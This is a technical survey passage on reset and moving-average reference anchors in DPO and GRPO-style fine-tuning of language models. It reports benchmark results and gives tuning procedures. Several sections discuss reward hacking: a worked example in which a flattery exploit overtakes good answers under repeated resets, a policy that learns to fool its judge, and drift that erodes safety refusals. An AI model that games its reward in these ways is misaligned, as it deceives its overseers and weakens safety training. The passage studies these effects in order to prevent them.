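The schedules are easier to compare by how many steps the anchor lags behind the policy. If the policy moves at a steady pace, a hard reset every τ steps gives an average lag of (τ − 1)/2 steps, and a soft update every m steps gives a lag of about m · η/(1 − η) steps.

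| Schedule | Average distance behind the policy |
|---|---|
| Soft update, α = 0.8, every step (DPO on Llama 3) | 0.25 steps |
| Soft update, α = 0.6, every step (DPO on Pythia) | 0.7 steps |
| Hard reset every 32 steps (DPO on Llama 3) | 16 steps |
| Hard reset every 160 steps (GGPO) | 80 steps |
| Hard reset every 400 steps (DeepSeek) | 200 steps |
| Hard reset every 512 steps (DPO on Pythia) | 256 steps |
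| Soft update, η = 0.99, every 10 steps (Zhang and Ba's GRPO runs) | about 1,000 steps |

Steps aren't the same size in every study, since learning rates and batch sizes differ. Even so, the range is wide enough that the labels "soft update" and "hard reset" are poor guides to how tightly an anchor constrains the policy.

The two DPO settings on Pythia are the strangest pair, because Gorbatovski and colleagues recommend both for the same models. A soft update with α = 0.6 acts more like removing the anchor than moving it, because the policy and the anchor stay almost identical at every step. D − D₀, the gain in log-odds over the anchor, stays near zero, so every preference pair keeps a weight of about 0.5 for the whole run. A fixed anchor with a very small β would also keep the weights near 0.5.

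### Moving the anchor in preference tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues applied both schedules to DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. IPO trains the policy's log-odds to exceed the anchor's by a set amount, and KTO learns from responses labeled good or bad without needing pairs. They call the versions with a moving anchor TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO, where TR stands for trust region.

Gorbatovski and colleagues start from the known problem that the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses often both fall during DPO, so probability moves to text outside the dataset. Let s = β · (D₀ − D). Part of the curvature of the loss is proportional to σ(s) · (1 − σ(s)), which is 0.25 at the start, when s = 0, and 0.045 once s reaches −3. They suggest that as this curvature vanishes, training can't easily reverse a decline that began early, and that replacing the anchor helps by returning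 s to zero. In a toy problem with 100 random seeds, plain DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while both moving-anchor versions raised the probability of the preferred sequences. The curvature explanation is still a hypothesis, because a reset also restores each pair's weight to 0.5, so the benefit could come from training longer on pairs that plain DPO had stopped learning from.

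#### The Pythia tests

Gorbatovski and colleagues first varied the update schedule on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with β = 0.05. GPT-4 compared the model's outputs with those of plain DPO on 500 test prompts from each of two datasets, one of assistant dialogues and one of Reddit summaries. Soft updates worked best with α between 0.5 and 0.6. Hard resets worked better as the interval between them grew from 64 to 512 steps, and resetting every 512 steps gave a statistically significant gain on both datasets.

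They then kept α = 0.6 and the 512-step interval and tested all three methods on Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. This gave 18 comparisons between each schedule and a fixed anchor, two of which had helped to pick the settings. The hard reset won more prompts than it lost in 15 of the 18, by as much as 16.6 percentage points. The soft update won more than it lost in only 10, about what chance would give, and with DPO on the 6.9-billion model it lost more prompts than it won on both datasets.

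With 500 prompts, a margin of about 8 points is two standard errors, so most of the single comparisons are weak evidence on their own. A result of 15 out of 18 is much harder to get by chance. The Pythia results are fairly good evidence for infrequent hard resets but poor evidence for very fast soft updates.

In experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, lowering β with a fixed anchor did not match the best quality reached by moving the anchor. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model at several values of β and compared quality at equal KL divergence from the original SFT model. GPT-4 scored answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. The methods did equally well close to the SFT model, but farther away, quality began to fall sooner with a fixed anchor. The β/T rule implies that solving each round exactly would have produced no difference,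 so the benefit has to come from how training proceeds. This is the most useful result in the paper, though it rests on one small model and an automatic judge.

#### The Llama 3 tests

The gains were larger with Llama 3 8B. In one setting the researchers fine-tuned the base model themselves before preference tuning, and in the other they started from Meta's instruction-tuned version. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores. The hard resets came every 32 steps, and the soft updates used α = 0.8.

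| Starting model and method | Fixed anchor | Soft update | Hard reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Base, IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Base, KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| Instruct, DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Instruct, IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Instruct, KTO | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

For the base model, the better schedule gained 9.5 points with DPO, 15.1 with IPO and 2.3 with KTO. For the instruction-tuned model, the gains were 3.2, 8.0 and 8.2. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, the improvements were mostly smaller. DPO with hard resets scored 32.4 on the instruction-tuned model, slightly below the 32.6 it scored with a fixed anchor.

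The fixed-anchor scores come from an earlier paper whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues copied, so some of the gap could reflect differences in code or tuning. Such differences could more easily explain a gain of 2 or 3 points than one of 15. The best settings also differed from those in the Pythia tests, with hard resets 16 times as frequent. Gorbatovski and colleagues say that the best values vary with the task and model size, and that long intervals may not suit small datasets.

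IPO has a specific reason to gain from a moving anchor. Its loss for a pair is

(D − D₀ − 1/(2β))²

With a fixed anchor, training stops changing the policy once its log-odds exceed the anchor's by 1/(2β). Each time the anchor is reset to the current policy, that target rises by another 1/(2β), so resets can make up for a β that was set too large.

### A fixed anchor against a refreshed one in GGPO

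The GGPO paper has the cleanest ablation among the reinforcement learning studies. Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 73,000 mathematics problems for 8,000 optimizer updates with β = 0.01. They changed only the anchor's schedule and repeated the test for three algorithms. GRPO adds the anchor as a penalty on top of its reward signal. GGPO and AGRO, the algorithm from *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, build the anchor into the target that the policy is trained to match. The table gives average accuracy on 1,506 problems from five benchmarks, on which the model scored 19.2 percent before training.

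| Algorithm | Fixed anchor | Hard reset every 160 updates | Hard reset every 320 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.64 | 42.40 | 42.48 |
| AGRO | 41.48 | 45.07 | 43.86 |
| GGPO | 32.96 | 46.58 | 44.96 |

Refreshing the anchor every 160 updates roughly doubled what GGPO gained from training. The score at each algorithm's default setting (a fixed anchor for GRPO, a refresh every 160 updates for the others) is an average over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The other scores come from single runs. GGPO's 13.6-point effect and AGRO's 3.6-point effect are still large enough to trust, but GRPO's three scores are too close to tell apart.

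GRPO is the best of the three algorithms when the anchor is fixed and the worst when it is refreshed, so a benchmark that used only a fixed anchor would lead anyone willing to refresh it to choose the wrong algorithm.

The anchor's reset schedule also mattered far more than β. At β = 0.1, ten times the default, GGPO scored 30.98 with a fixed anchor and 45.50 with the anchor reset every 160 updates. At β = 0.001 with resets, it scored 46.78.

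Much of the GGPO effect is damage from a stale anchor. Zhang and Zhang also ran GGPO with the anchor removed from its response weights, and that version scored 45.12. GGPO with a refreshed anchor scored about 1.5 points higher than this, while GGPO with a fixed anchor scored about 12 points lower. One plausible cause is that GGPO weights correct answers unevenly, and the weighting becomes more extreme the longer the anchor stays fixed. At β = 0.1, Zhang and Zhang found the weights more concentrated on a few correct answers under a fixed anchor, but they don't claim that this explains the accuracy gap.

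Resetting the anchor made the models' output less varied. At the end of training, GGPO's policy entropy was 0.35 with a fixed anchor and 0.19 with resets every 160 updates, and AGRO's was 0.19 and 0.07. Some of that drop is expected from learning, since a model puts more probability on fewer outputs as training improves its answers. With resets, GGPO still solved 73.9 percent of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with about 69 percent for AGRO with resets and for GRPO with its fixed anchor.

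The experiment gives little evidence about the best interval. Zhang and Zhang chose 160 because it matched how often they saved checkpoints, and the only other interval they compared, 320, did worse for both AGRO and GGPO. An interval of 80 or 40 might do better still.

### An averaged anchor and a new KL estimate

Zhang and Ba changed two parts of GRPO at once. They made the anchor a moving average and estimated the KL penalty differently. The usual estimate uses only the token that the policy sampled. Theirs computes the exact contribution of the most likely tokens at each position, 32 in the recommended setting, and estimates the rest from one extra sample.

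They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to answer questions using a search engine and tested it on seven datasets. Here they added the changes one at a time, so their effects can be separated.

| Training method | Average score over seven datasets |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5.9% |
| GRPO with a fixed anchor | 31.2% |
| GRPO with an averaged anchor | 34.8% |
| Averaged anchor and new estimate of the usual KL | 36.4% |
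| Averaged anchor and new estimate of the reversed KL | 42.3% |

The main improvement over GRPO is about 11 points, a relative gain of 35.6 percent. The averaged anchor accounts for 3.6 of those points, and the new form of the penalty accounts for the rest. The averaged anchor improved results on all seven datasets, by 0.3 to 6.6 points.

Moving the anchor did not help when the penalty was badly chosen. WARP, an earlier method that combines an averaged anchor with a penalty on the whole response, reached only 10.6 percent on the same tasks, which Zhang and Ba attribute to that form of penalty.

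The mathematics gain is harder to attribute to a specific change. Starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Zhang and Ba's method scored 53.9 percent on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, against 50.8 for GRPO. Averaged over six benchmarks, the scores were 52.8 and 50.3. The abstract attributes the gain to the two changes together, while the experiments section attributes it to the averaged anchor. The search results suggest that the anchor alone adds a few points, which is consistent with either explanation.

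Zhang and Ba's results for GRPO seem to conflict with those of Zhang and Zhang, who found that moving the anchor made no difference to GRPO. The two studies differ in task, starting model, schedule and version of GRPO, and β was 0.001 in one and 0.01 in the other. One possible reason for the conflict is that a 1.7-billion-parameter model learning mathematics over 8,000 small updates never moved far enough from its anchor for GRPO's penalty to hold it back, while the search task required larger changes in behavior. Neither study tested the other's schedule, so the question is open. A developer using GRPO should expect moving the anchor to add between zero and a few points.

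### Resets that came with other changes

*Scaling Up RL* is probably the best-known case for hard resets, and it is the hardest to interpret. NVIDIA's researchers trained their small reasoning model in eight consecutive runs that took about 16,000 GPU-hours. The final model beat its starting point by 14.7 percent on mathematics benchmarks and 13.9 percent on coding.

Only the step from Run 1 to Run 2 comes close to a test of the reset. Run 1 became unstable toward its end. For Run 2, the researchers replaced the anchor, cleared the optimizer and kept the rest of the setup, and validation scores continued to rise. When they extended Run 1 without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply. The reset therefore helped, but the benefit could have come from the new anchor or the cleared optimizer. The anchor exerted very little force with β at 0.0001, so clearing the optimizer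 may well have been the cause.

Later runs changed much more:

- Run 3 added instruction-following data.
- Runs 4 and 5 penalized responses that failed to end properly.
- Runs 6 and 7 doubled the responses per prompt from 16 to 32, with two resets along the way.
- Run 8 doubled the context window to about 16,000 tokens and went back to 16 responses.

Any of these could have restarted progress. The validation set used to trigger the resets also drew on the same benchmarks as the final evaluation, which may have inflated the results on them.

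A small experiment would show whether the anchor is holding back a particular run. When progress stalls, the developer copies the training state and continues it in four ways for a few hundred steps: unchanged, with a new anchor, with a cleared optimizer, and with both changes. If clearing the optimizer alone restores progress, the anchor wasn't the problem. If none of the changes does, the likely cause is the reward, the data or the limits of the model.

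### Setting an interval

The published intervals are only rough starting points. For reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the intervals were 160 updates (Zhang and Zhang) and 400 updates (DeepSeek). The DeepSeek run also used twice as many responses per step and twice the learning rate, so it did about five times as much training between anchor resets. For DPO, the useful intervals ranged from 32 to 512 steps.

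A developer can do better by measuring how hard the anchor is pulling. Training follows the reward gradient minus the KL gradient. Let ρ be the part of the KL gradient that points against the reward gradient, divided by the size of the reward gradient. At ρ = 0 the anchor has no effect, and at ρ = 1 it has stopped the policy. In the simple model that gave the speed limit for averaged anchors, ρ after k steps with a fixed anchor is

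ρ = 1 − (1 − αβλ)ᵏ

where α is again the step size and λ the curvature. If the developer resets each time ρ reaches a certain level, the policy's average speed between resets is about ρ / (−log(1 − ρ)) of its speed without an anchor.

| ρ at the moment of the reset | Average speed as a share of free speed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 32% |

The formula for speed doesn't involve the learning rate, β or the curvature separately, so the developer doesn't need to know them. Real training has many directions with different curvatures, and Adam rescales the gradients, so the table is only a guide.

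This suggests the following procedure.

1. Choose β as for a fixed anchor, by trying several values on short runs.
2. Start training with a fixed anchor. Every 20 steps or so, compute the two gradients separately on one batch and record ρ, averaging over several batches because single estimates are noisy.
3. If ρ stays below about 0.2 for the length of the planned run, keep the anchor fixed. It isn't holding the policy back, and resets would only add complexity.
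4. Otherwise, take the step at which ρ reaches about 0.5 as the first interval. With αβλ = 0.01, that is step 69.
5. Run the training with that interval, with a quarter of it and with four times it, all at the same β. Compare the policies on held-out prompts, using a judge other than the training reward. In the GGPO test, doubling the interval cost 1.6 points, so a comparison of neighboring intervals needs two or three random seeds.
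6. Divide β by the number of resets in the planned run. This is roughly the strength with which the original anchor still holds the policy at the end. If the reward is a learned proxy and the result is far below any β that the developer would have accepted with a fixed anchor, use fewer resets.
7. Copy the weights and leave the optimizer alone, unless the four-way test has shown that clearing it helps.

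To use a soft update instead, the developer can choose η so that the anchor lags the policy by the same number of steps on average. If the hard reset happens every τ steps and the soft update every m steps, the matching η is about 1 − 2m/τ. For τ = 160 and a soft update at every step, η is about 0.99. The choice between the two is mostly practical. A soft update avoids the jump in speed after each reset. With a hard reset, the developer has a clear record of which policy served as the anchor at each point and can test that policy before copying it.

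In DPO, the interval also has to fit the size of the dataset. One pass over 64,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes 500 steps, so with a 512-step interval the anchor would never be reset in a single-pass run. Five to ten resets over the whole run would be a more sensible first guess than any interval from the literature.

#### Signs that the interval is wrong

| What the developer observes | Interval probably too long | Interval probably too short |
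|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the current anchor | Climbs, then flattens while reward also stops rising | Stays near zero throughout |
| Reward after each reset | Jumps, then stalls again before the next reset | Rises at the same rate before and after |
| Effect of a tenfold change in β | Large | Almost none |
| Distance from the original anchor | Levels off early | Grows as fast as in a run with no KL term |
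| Held-out quality | Flat, along with the reward | Falls while the training reward keeps rising |

The rows are more reliable together than alone. A flat reward can also mean that the model has learned all it can from the data, and the four-way test shows which explanation is right. A KL divergence near zero is harmless when a program checks the answers and the developer would have accepted training without an anchor. GGPO worked best when it replaced the anchor every 160 updates, and its average log-ratio to the anchor was then only 0.6 nats per response.

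NVIDIA's researchers treated a sudden spike in KL divergence as one reason to reset the anchor, but a spike can also mean that the policy has started to produce broken text, as when their model began repeating its answers and failed to stop. Before resetting, the developer should read a few dozen responses. If they are broken, the developer should return both the anchor and the trained policy to the same checkpoint from before the spike.

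## Keeping a moving anchor from drifting

A run that resets its anchor many times ends up following the reward, which is a problem if the reward is slightly wrong. Suppose a reward model scores a good response at 1, a response that exploits a flaw in the model through heavy flattery, for example, at 1.2, and everything else at 0. The original anchor gives the good response a probability of 0.30 and the exploit a probability of 0.001.

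With a fixed anchor at β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the exploit's odds against the good response by e^(0.2/0.5), about 1.5. The exploit ends up with 0.5 percent of the good response's probability. With resets, every exact round multiplies the odds by the same factor again:

exploit's probability / good response's probability = (0.001/0.30) · exp(0.4 · T)

| Round | Probability of the good response | Probability of the exploit | Average training reward |
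|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.004 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.03 |
| 15 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.18 |

The training reward rises in every round, but the good response is most likely after the third, and the exploit overtakes it in the fifteenth. In general, the exploit overtakes the good response once the number of rounds T exceeds β times the log of their starting probability ratio (good to exploit), divided by the reward gap. If that gap were 0.02 instead of 0.2, this would take 143 rounds, so a run with five or ten resets can tolerate small errors in the reward. Fifteen rounds at β = 0.5 have the same optimum as a fixed anchor at β = 0.033, so repeated resets can bring a developer to an effective β they would never have chosen.

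### A second KL term to the original model

*Direct Advantage Regression* contrasts two uses of a KL term. A penalty toward the latest policy limits the size of each update, and a penalty toward a fixed reference guards against reward hacking. A developer can use both at once:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · [λ · KL(π ‖ πₜ) + (1 − λ) · KL(π ‖ π₀)]

Here πₜ is the latest anchor, π₀ is the original one, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. As with any pair of anchors, the two penalties act as one penalty toward a geometric average. Let dₜ be the amount by which the policy's log-odds between two responses exceed the original anchor's after t rounds, and let Δ be their reward difference. Then

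dₜ₊₁ = λ · dₜ + Δ/β

Starting from d₀ = 0, this gives

dₜ = (Δ/β) · (1 − λᵗ)/(1 − λ)

As t grows, λᵗ vanishes and dₜ approaches Δ/(β · (1 − λ)), so the drift has a limit however many rounds the developer runs. This limit is the optimum for a fixed original anchor with strength β(1 − λ). The table gives its value for the example at β = 0.5.

| λ | Long-run strength β(1 − λ) | Plain rounds with the same effect | Exploit's probability relative to the good response |
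|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed anchor) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.74% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 18% |
| 1 (plain resets) | 0 | no limit | overtakes in round 15 |

A developer can set λ by choosing the strength β_min of the weakest fixed anchor they would accept and taking λ = 1 − β_min/β. With β = 0.5 and β_min = 0.2, λ is 0.6.

Unfinished rounds slow convergence but don't change the limit. If each round covers only a fraction f of the way to its optimum, the gap to the limit is multiplied by 1 − f(1 − λ) per round instead of λ. The second term also lets a policy recover after a flawed reward model is fixed. If the developer repairs the reward model after ten rounds so that the exploit and the good response score the same, a policy trained with plain resets keeps the extra odds it has already given the exploit. With λ = 0.5, the excess log-odds halve in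 every later round.

However, this approach requires running a third model, or storing its log-probabilities, for every sampled response during training. It also loses the guarantee of reaching the best policy within the support of the data. In the earlier example with two doors, the two-term policy at β = 0.5 and λ = 0.5 levels off at an average reward of 0.87, while plain resets approach 1. A fixed anchor at the same β levels off at 0.59.

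Training with the second term ends at the same point as training with a weaker fixed anchor. The second term can therefore only beat a well-chosen fixed anchor through the path that training takes, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Conservative policy iteration with neural networks

Hu and colleagues reached the same objective in offline reinforcement learning. Their theory requires only the moving anchor, but the neural networks they trained that way, starting from the behavior policy, performed poorly whether they took one gradient step per round or several. They attribute this to small shifts outside the data that build up when rounds end before the optimization is complete.

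The working version changes about one line of TD3+BC's code. It penalizes the distance of the policy's action from both the recorded action and the action the policy would have taken two gradient steps earlier. The rest, including the value estimates, works as in TD3+BC.

The formula printed for this objective contains an extra λ. It weights the behavior term by β(1 − λ)λ, which is 0.09β at both λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9. But in the paper's experiment, λ = 0.1 held the policy too tightly to the behavior policy, while λ = 0.9 gave it too little guidance, and performance at that setting rose early but ended poorly. These results fit a weight of β(1 − λ), as in the derivation above, so anyone who reimplements the method should drop the extra factor. Hu and colleagues used λ = 0.5 or 0.7 on every dataset.

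The table sums D4RL scores. The narrower locomotion column leaves out the three random datasets, for which Hu and colleagues didn't report scores for every method.

| Method | 12 locomotion datasets | All 15 locomotion datasets | 6 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, standard strength | 992 | 1,013 | 164 |
| TD3+BC, same β as conservative policy iteration | 1,023 | 1,079 | 188 |
| TD3+BC, strength varied during training | 1,113 | – | – |
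| Conservative policy iteration | 1,128 | 1,193 | 416 |
| The same with two policies | 1,141 | 1,207 | 439 |

On locomotion, much of the gain comes from tuning β. Hu and colleagues chose β separately for each dataset, while standard TD3+BC uses one setting throughout. A fixed anchor whose strength varied by dataset closed 89 percent of the gap between standard TD3+BC and the moving anchor on the 12 datasets. On random Hopper data, the tuned β alone raised TD3+BC's score from 8.5 to 28.8, and the moving anchor added less than a point.

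The comparison at equal β still favors conservative policy iteration, because its long-run pull toward the data is only β(1 − λ), or 30 to 50 percent of β. A fair comparison would use a fixed anchor at that lower strength. The moving term also trails the policy by only two gradient steps, so it exerts little force. Hu and colleagues address this problem by training two policies side by side and using whichever has the higher estimated value as the moving anchor for both.

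The mazes are better evidence for the method. At the same β, the fixed anchor scored 0 on both of the largest mazes, while conservative policy iteration scored 20.6 (standard deviation 16.3) and 45.2. These tasks require stitching, where theory predicts that a refined anchor should help most. But even this result doesn't isolate the effect of moving the anchor, because there is no comparison with a fixed anchor at β(1 − λ).

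### An image generator that lost its anchor

*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows how drift can damage an image generator. The study applied DPO to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model that works by gradually removing noise. Copying the trained model into the anchor every 32 training steps left the model unable to produce plausible images, and more frequent copying did more damage. Once the anchor itself had degraded, staying close to it no longer protected the model.

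They considered adding a second KL term from the trained model to the pretrained one, but expected it to restrict exploration too much and didn't report testing it. Instead they limited how far the anchor could move from the pretrained model. At each update they estimated that distance from the difference between the two models' denoising errors on a small sample of preferred images. Once it passed a threshold, they froze the anchor for the rest of the run.

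In the exact theory, freezing the anchor after k resets limits the drift to k + 1 rounds. In the flattery example, four resets followed by a freeze would keep the exploit's probability at 2.5 percent of the good response's.

The table shows how often the resulting images scored higher than the pretrained model's, averaged over five automatic scorers.

| Change to the standard method | Average win rate |
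|---|---|
| None (fixed anchor) | 69.4% |
| Learning rate five times higher | 24.4% |
| β cut from 5,000 to 1,000 | 69.5% |
| Anchor sent back to the pretrained model at the threshold | 69.6% |
| Anchor frozen at the threshold | 76.8% |
| Frozen anchor, plus changes to how training weights the denoising steps | 78.8% |

Moving the anchor all the way back gained almost nothing, while freezing it near the threshold gained 7.4 points. The small effect of cutting β also suggests that the path of training matters, as it did in the language model experiments. However, the scorers are learned models, and one comes from the same project as the training pairs, so the win rates may partly reflect overoptimization.

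### Do resets raise or lower overoptimization?

Under the β/T rule, resets weaken the original anchor, so they should make overoptimization worse. But Gorbatovski and colleagues found that a moving anchor gave better quality than a fixed one at equal KL from the SFT model. Several explanations could reconcile this finding with the rule.

#### A learned reward

Perhaps resets are safe only when the reward is reliable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested resets with learned reward models on Reddit summaries. A larger reward model, the "gold" judge, labeled the smaller reward model's training data and scored the final policies, which allowed overoptimization to be measured directly. The table gives win rates against reference summaries. GRPO trains on fresh samples, and DPO trains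 on a fixed set of pairs.

| Model | GRPO, fixed anchor | GRPO, resets | DPO, fixed anchor | DPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

Resets gave large gains with GRPO on three of the four models, even though the reward was a learned proxy. Ackermann and colleagues also tried a range of fixed β values on the smallest Pythia model, and none matched the resets. So resets can help even when the reward is unreliable.

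The advantage disappeared on a second task, general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. With 0.5 billion parameters, resets scored 17.4 percent and a tuned fixed anchor scored 16.9. The scores were 27.1 and 27.6 with 1.5 billion parameters, and 49.2 and 52.8 with 3 billion. The researchers acknowledge that resets also need many more gradient steps. Part of the gain on summaries may therefore come from longer training.

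The accuracy of the preference signal does matter. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with three rounds of DPO, each anchored to the previous round's policy. In every round they generated new pairs and swapped the labels on a random share of them. The table gives win rates against the SFT model.

| Share of labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
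|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

Further rounds helped when the labels were clean and hurt when most were wrong. The bottom row is consistent with the accumulation argument, because a majority of wrong labels pushes every round in the same wrong direction. The middle rows are harder to interpret. With 1,000 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the fall from 61.5 to 59.7 could be chance. Random swaps at 10 or 30 percent also leave the majority preference correct, so any harm there would have to come from fitting noise rather than accumulated bias.

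#### Fresh samples or fixed data

Resets don't consistently work better when the policy generates its own training data. In the summary results, they helped GRPO, which trains on fresh samples, and left DPO almost unchanged. But Gorbatovski and colleagues got gains from resets with DPO on fixed pairs, including Reddit summaries and the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. GRPO also gained nothing from resets on AlpacaFarm.

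#### Curvature

The two groups also explain their gains through curvature, but in nearly opposite ways. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that a reset helps by restoring curvature that the DPO loss has lost. They point out that a smaller β also preserves curvature, but it did not match the resets in their experiments, which suggests that curvature is not the whole explanation.

Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets lead to flatter solutions, and that flatness is good. If a tiny change in a response makes the reward jump, the reward is probably wrong at that point, since true quality rarely changes so abruptly. They tracked three quantities through a run with resets:

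- the size of the policy's gradient;
- sharpness, the largest loss of reward under 32 small random changes to the parameters;
- the reward model's error on the policy's current responses, as judged by the gold model.

In each round, the gradient grew quickly just after the reset and shrank once the reward had leveled off. Sharpness and the reward model's error fell as the gradient shrank, so the next round began in a region where the reward model was more accurate.

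Dropping the KL term and penalizing the size of the gradient instead tests the idea more directly. On AlpacaFarm, this beat both a fixed anchor and resets at all three model sizes. The largest model scored 59.2 percent with the gradient penalty, 52.8 with a fixed anchor, and 49.2 with resets. When a small language model judged answers to school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained without protection learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent. A fixed KL term raised accuracy to 55.5 percent, and the gradient penalty raised it to 67.8.

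The proof behind this account assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, assumptions that don't hold for text, and the reward can still be wrong where it is flat. Even so, the experiments support flatness better than the other curvature explanation.

#### What follows for a developer

The algebra for the optimum shows that resets weaken the original anchor. Training with resets can still produce a better policy before reaching that optimum, and existing studies find this often but not reliably. Every study that used a learned signal relied on automatic judges and on models with at most 12 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for large models or human raters.

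With a learned reward, a few long rounds look safer than many short ones. Fewer rounds give errors less chance to accumulate, and longer rounds fit the flatness account, since the benefits appeared only after the reward had leveled off. The previous section's rule of resetting when the KL gradient cancels half of the reward gradient suits checkable rewards better, because accumulated errors are less of a concern there.

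### Averaging weights

A developer can limit drift by averaging models' parameters instead of adding a KL term. Fu and Xue made each new anchor a weighted average of all the policies so far. They learned the weights from the preference data, with an entropy bonus to keep any single policy from getting all the weight. With 10 percent of labels swapped, this scored 68.4 percent after three rounds, compared with 59.7 percent for rounds without averaging and 63.7 percent for averaging with equal weights. With half the labels swapped, the method made almost no difference.

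A rough calculation shows why averaging slows drift. Suppose that averaging weights has about the same effect as averaging log-odds, which is plausible only for models that are close together, and that the average includes the original model. With equal weights, the policy's gain in log-odds after T rounds is then

(Δ/β) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)

This sum grows like the logarithm of T, while plain resets give a gain proportional to T. After three rounds the multiplier is 1.8 instead of 3. The exploit in the flattery example would need almost 900,000 rounds to overtake the good response.

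Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combined three kinds of averaging:

1. Train several policies independently, each anchored to a moving average of its own weights that shifts 1 percent of the way toward the policy at every step.
2. Merge the resulting policies into one model.
3. Average the merged model with the model that training started from, and use the result to start the next iteration.

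They report that, with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, this gives more reward at the same KL than ordinary training. But their main comparison measures reward with the same reward model that the policies optimized, so it can't show whether overoptimization fell. The method also multiplies the compute needed for training by the number of independent policies.

The third step is useful even on its own because it needs no further training. Under the same rough assumption about log-odds, a model halfway between the original and a policy that has drifted for ten rounds would behave as that policy did after five rounds. In the flattery example, this would lower the exploit's probability from 0.15 to 0.02. A developer can build several such mixtures in minutes and choose among them with a held-out judge.

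Another option is to reset the trained policy itself. At intervals, the developer replaces the policy with a moving average of its own weights, which pulls it partway back toward the original model, and then resets the average to the original model. If the average moves 1 percent toward the policy per step and resets are 100 steps apart, the original weights still make up about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰) of the average at each reset. On small tasks and a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, this gave higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps.

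Averaging can also improve an anchor that stays fixed. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* averages the weights of two independently trained SFT models and uses the result as the anchor. It reports better results than standard PPO on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The policies moved further from this anchor without becoming unstable. However, averaging does not correct an error that both SFT models share.

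### Anchoring to a frozen aligned model

Drift can also weaken safety training. Suppose a chat model refuses a dangerous request 99 percent of the time, and a developer continues training it with a helpfulness reward that scores compliance 1 point higher than refusal. At β = 0.5, one round with a fixed anchor raises compliance from 1 to 7 percent. If the anchor is reset to the current model after each round, compliance reaches 36 percent after two rounds and 80 percent after three.

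Safety behavior may be fragile even when the reward doesn't oppose it. Ji et al. (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that further fine-tuning undermines alignment far more than it undermines what a model learned in pretraining. Performance fell quickly as the model moved back toward its pretrained behavior, then declined more slowly. This tendency was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data. They didn't test reinforcement learning with a moving anchor, so the result shows that the risk is real but doesn't measure it for this case.

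The natural remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the aligned model and add a KL term toward it. This term acts only on the prompts the developer computes it on, as the InstructGPT team's failed attempt to protect reading skills showed. A coding run would therefore need a separate stream of prompts that call for refusal, along with harmless prompts that resemble them. If no reward applies to these prompts, the frozen model's behavior is optimal on them at any positive β. The policy's behavior on them then changes only because training on the coding task updates shared parameters.

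If the reward does apply to these prompts, the developer has to set β high enough to counteract it. To keep compliance below 2 percent in the example, a fixed anchor would need a β of at least 1.5 on the safety prompts, three times its value elsewhere. This figure is inferred from the log-odds rule, and a developer should test it on a small model before relying on it.

### What to monitor

The KL divergence from the latest anchor returns to zero at every reset, so it can't reveal slow drift. These measurements can, if the developer takes them before each reset on the same prompts:

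- KL from the original model. The prompts should include kinds that are missing from training.
- The gap between the training reward and a held-out judge. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats this gap as the measure of overoptimization. The judge should have different training data from the reward model, or it may share the same flaws.
- Diversity. Gorbatovski and colleagues used Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's responses overlap with one another. For problems with checkable answers, the number of distinct correct solutions is more informative, because variety also falls when a model stops making mistakes.
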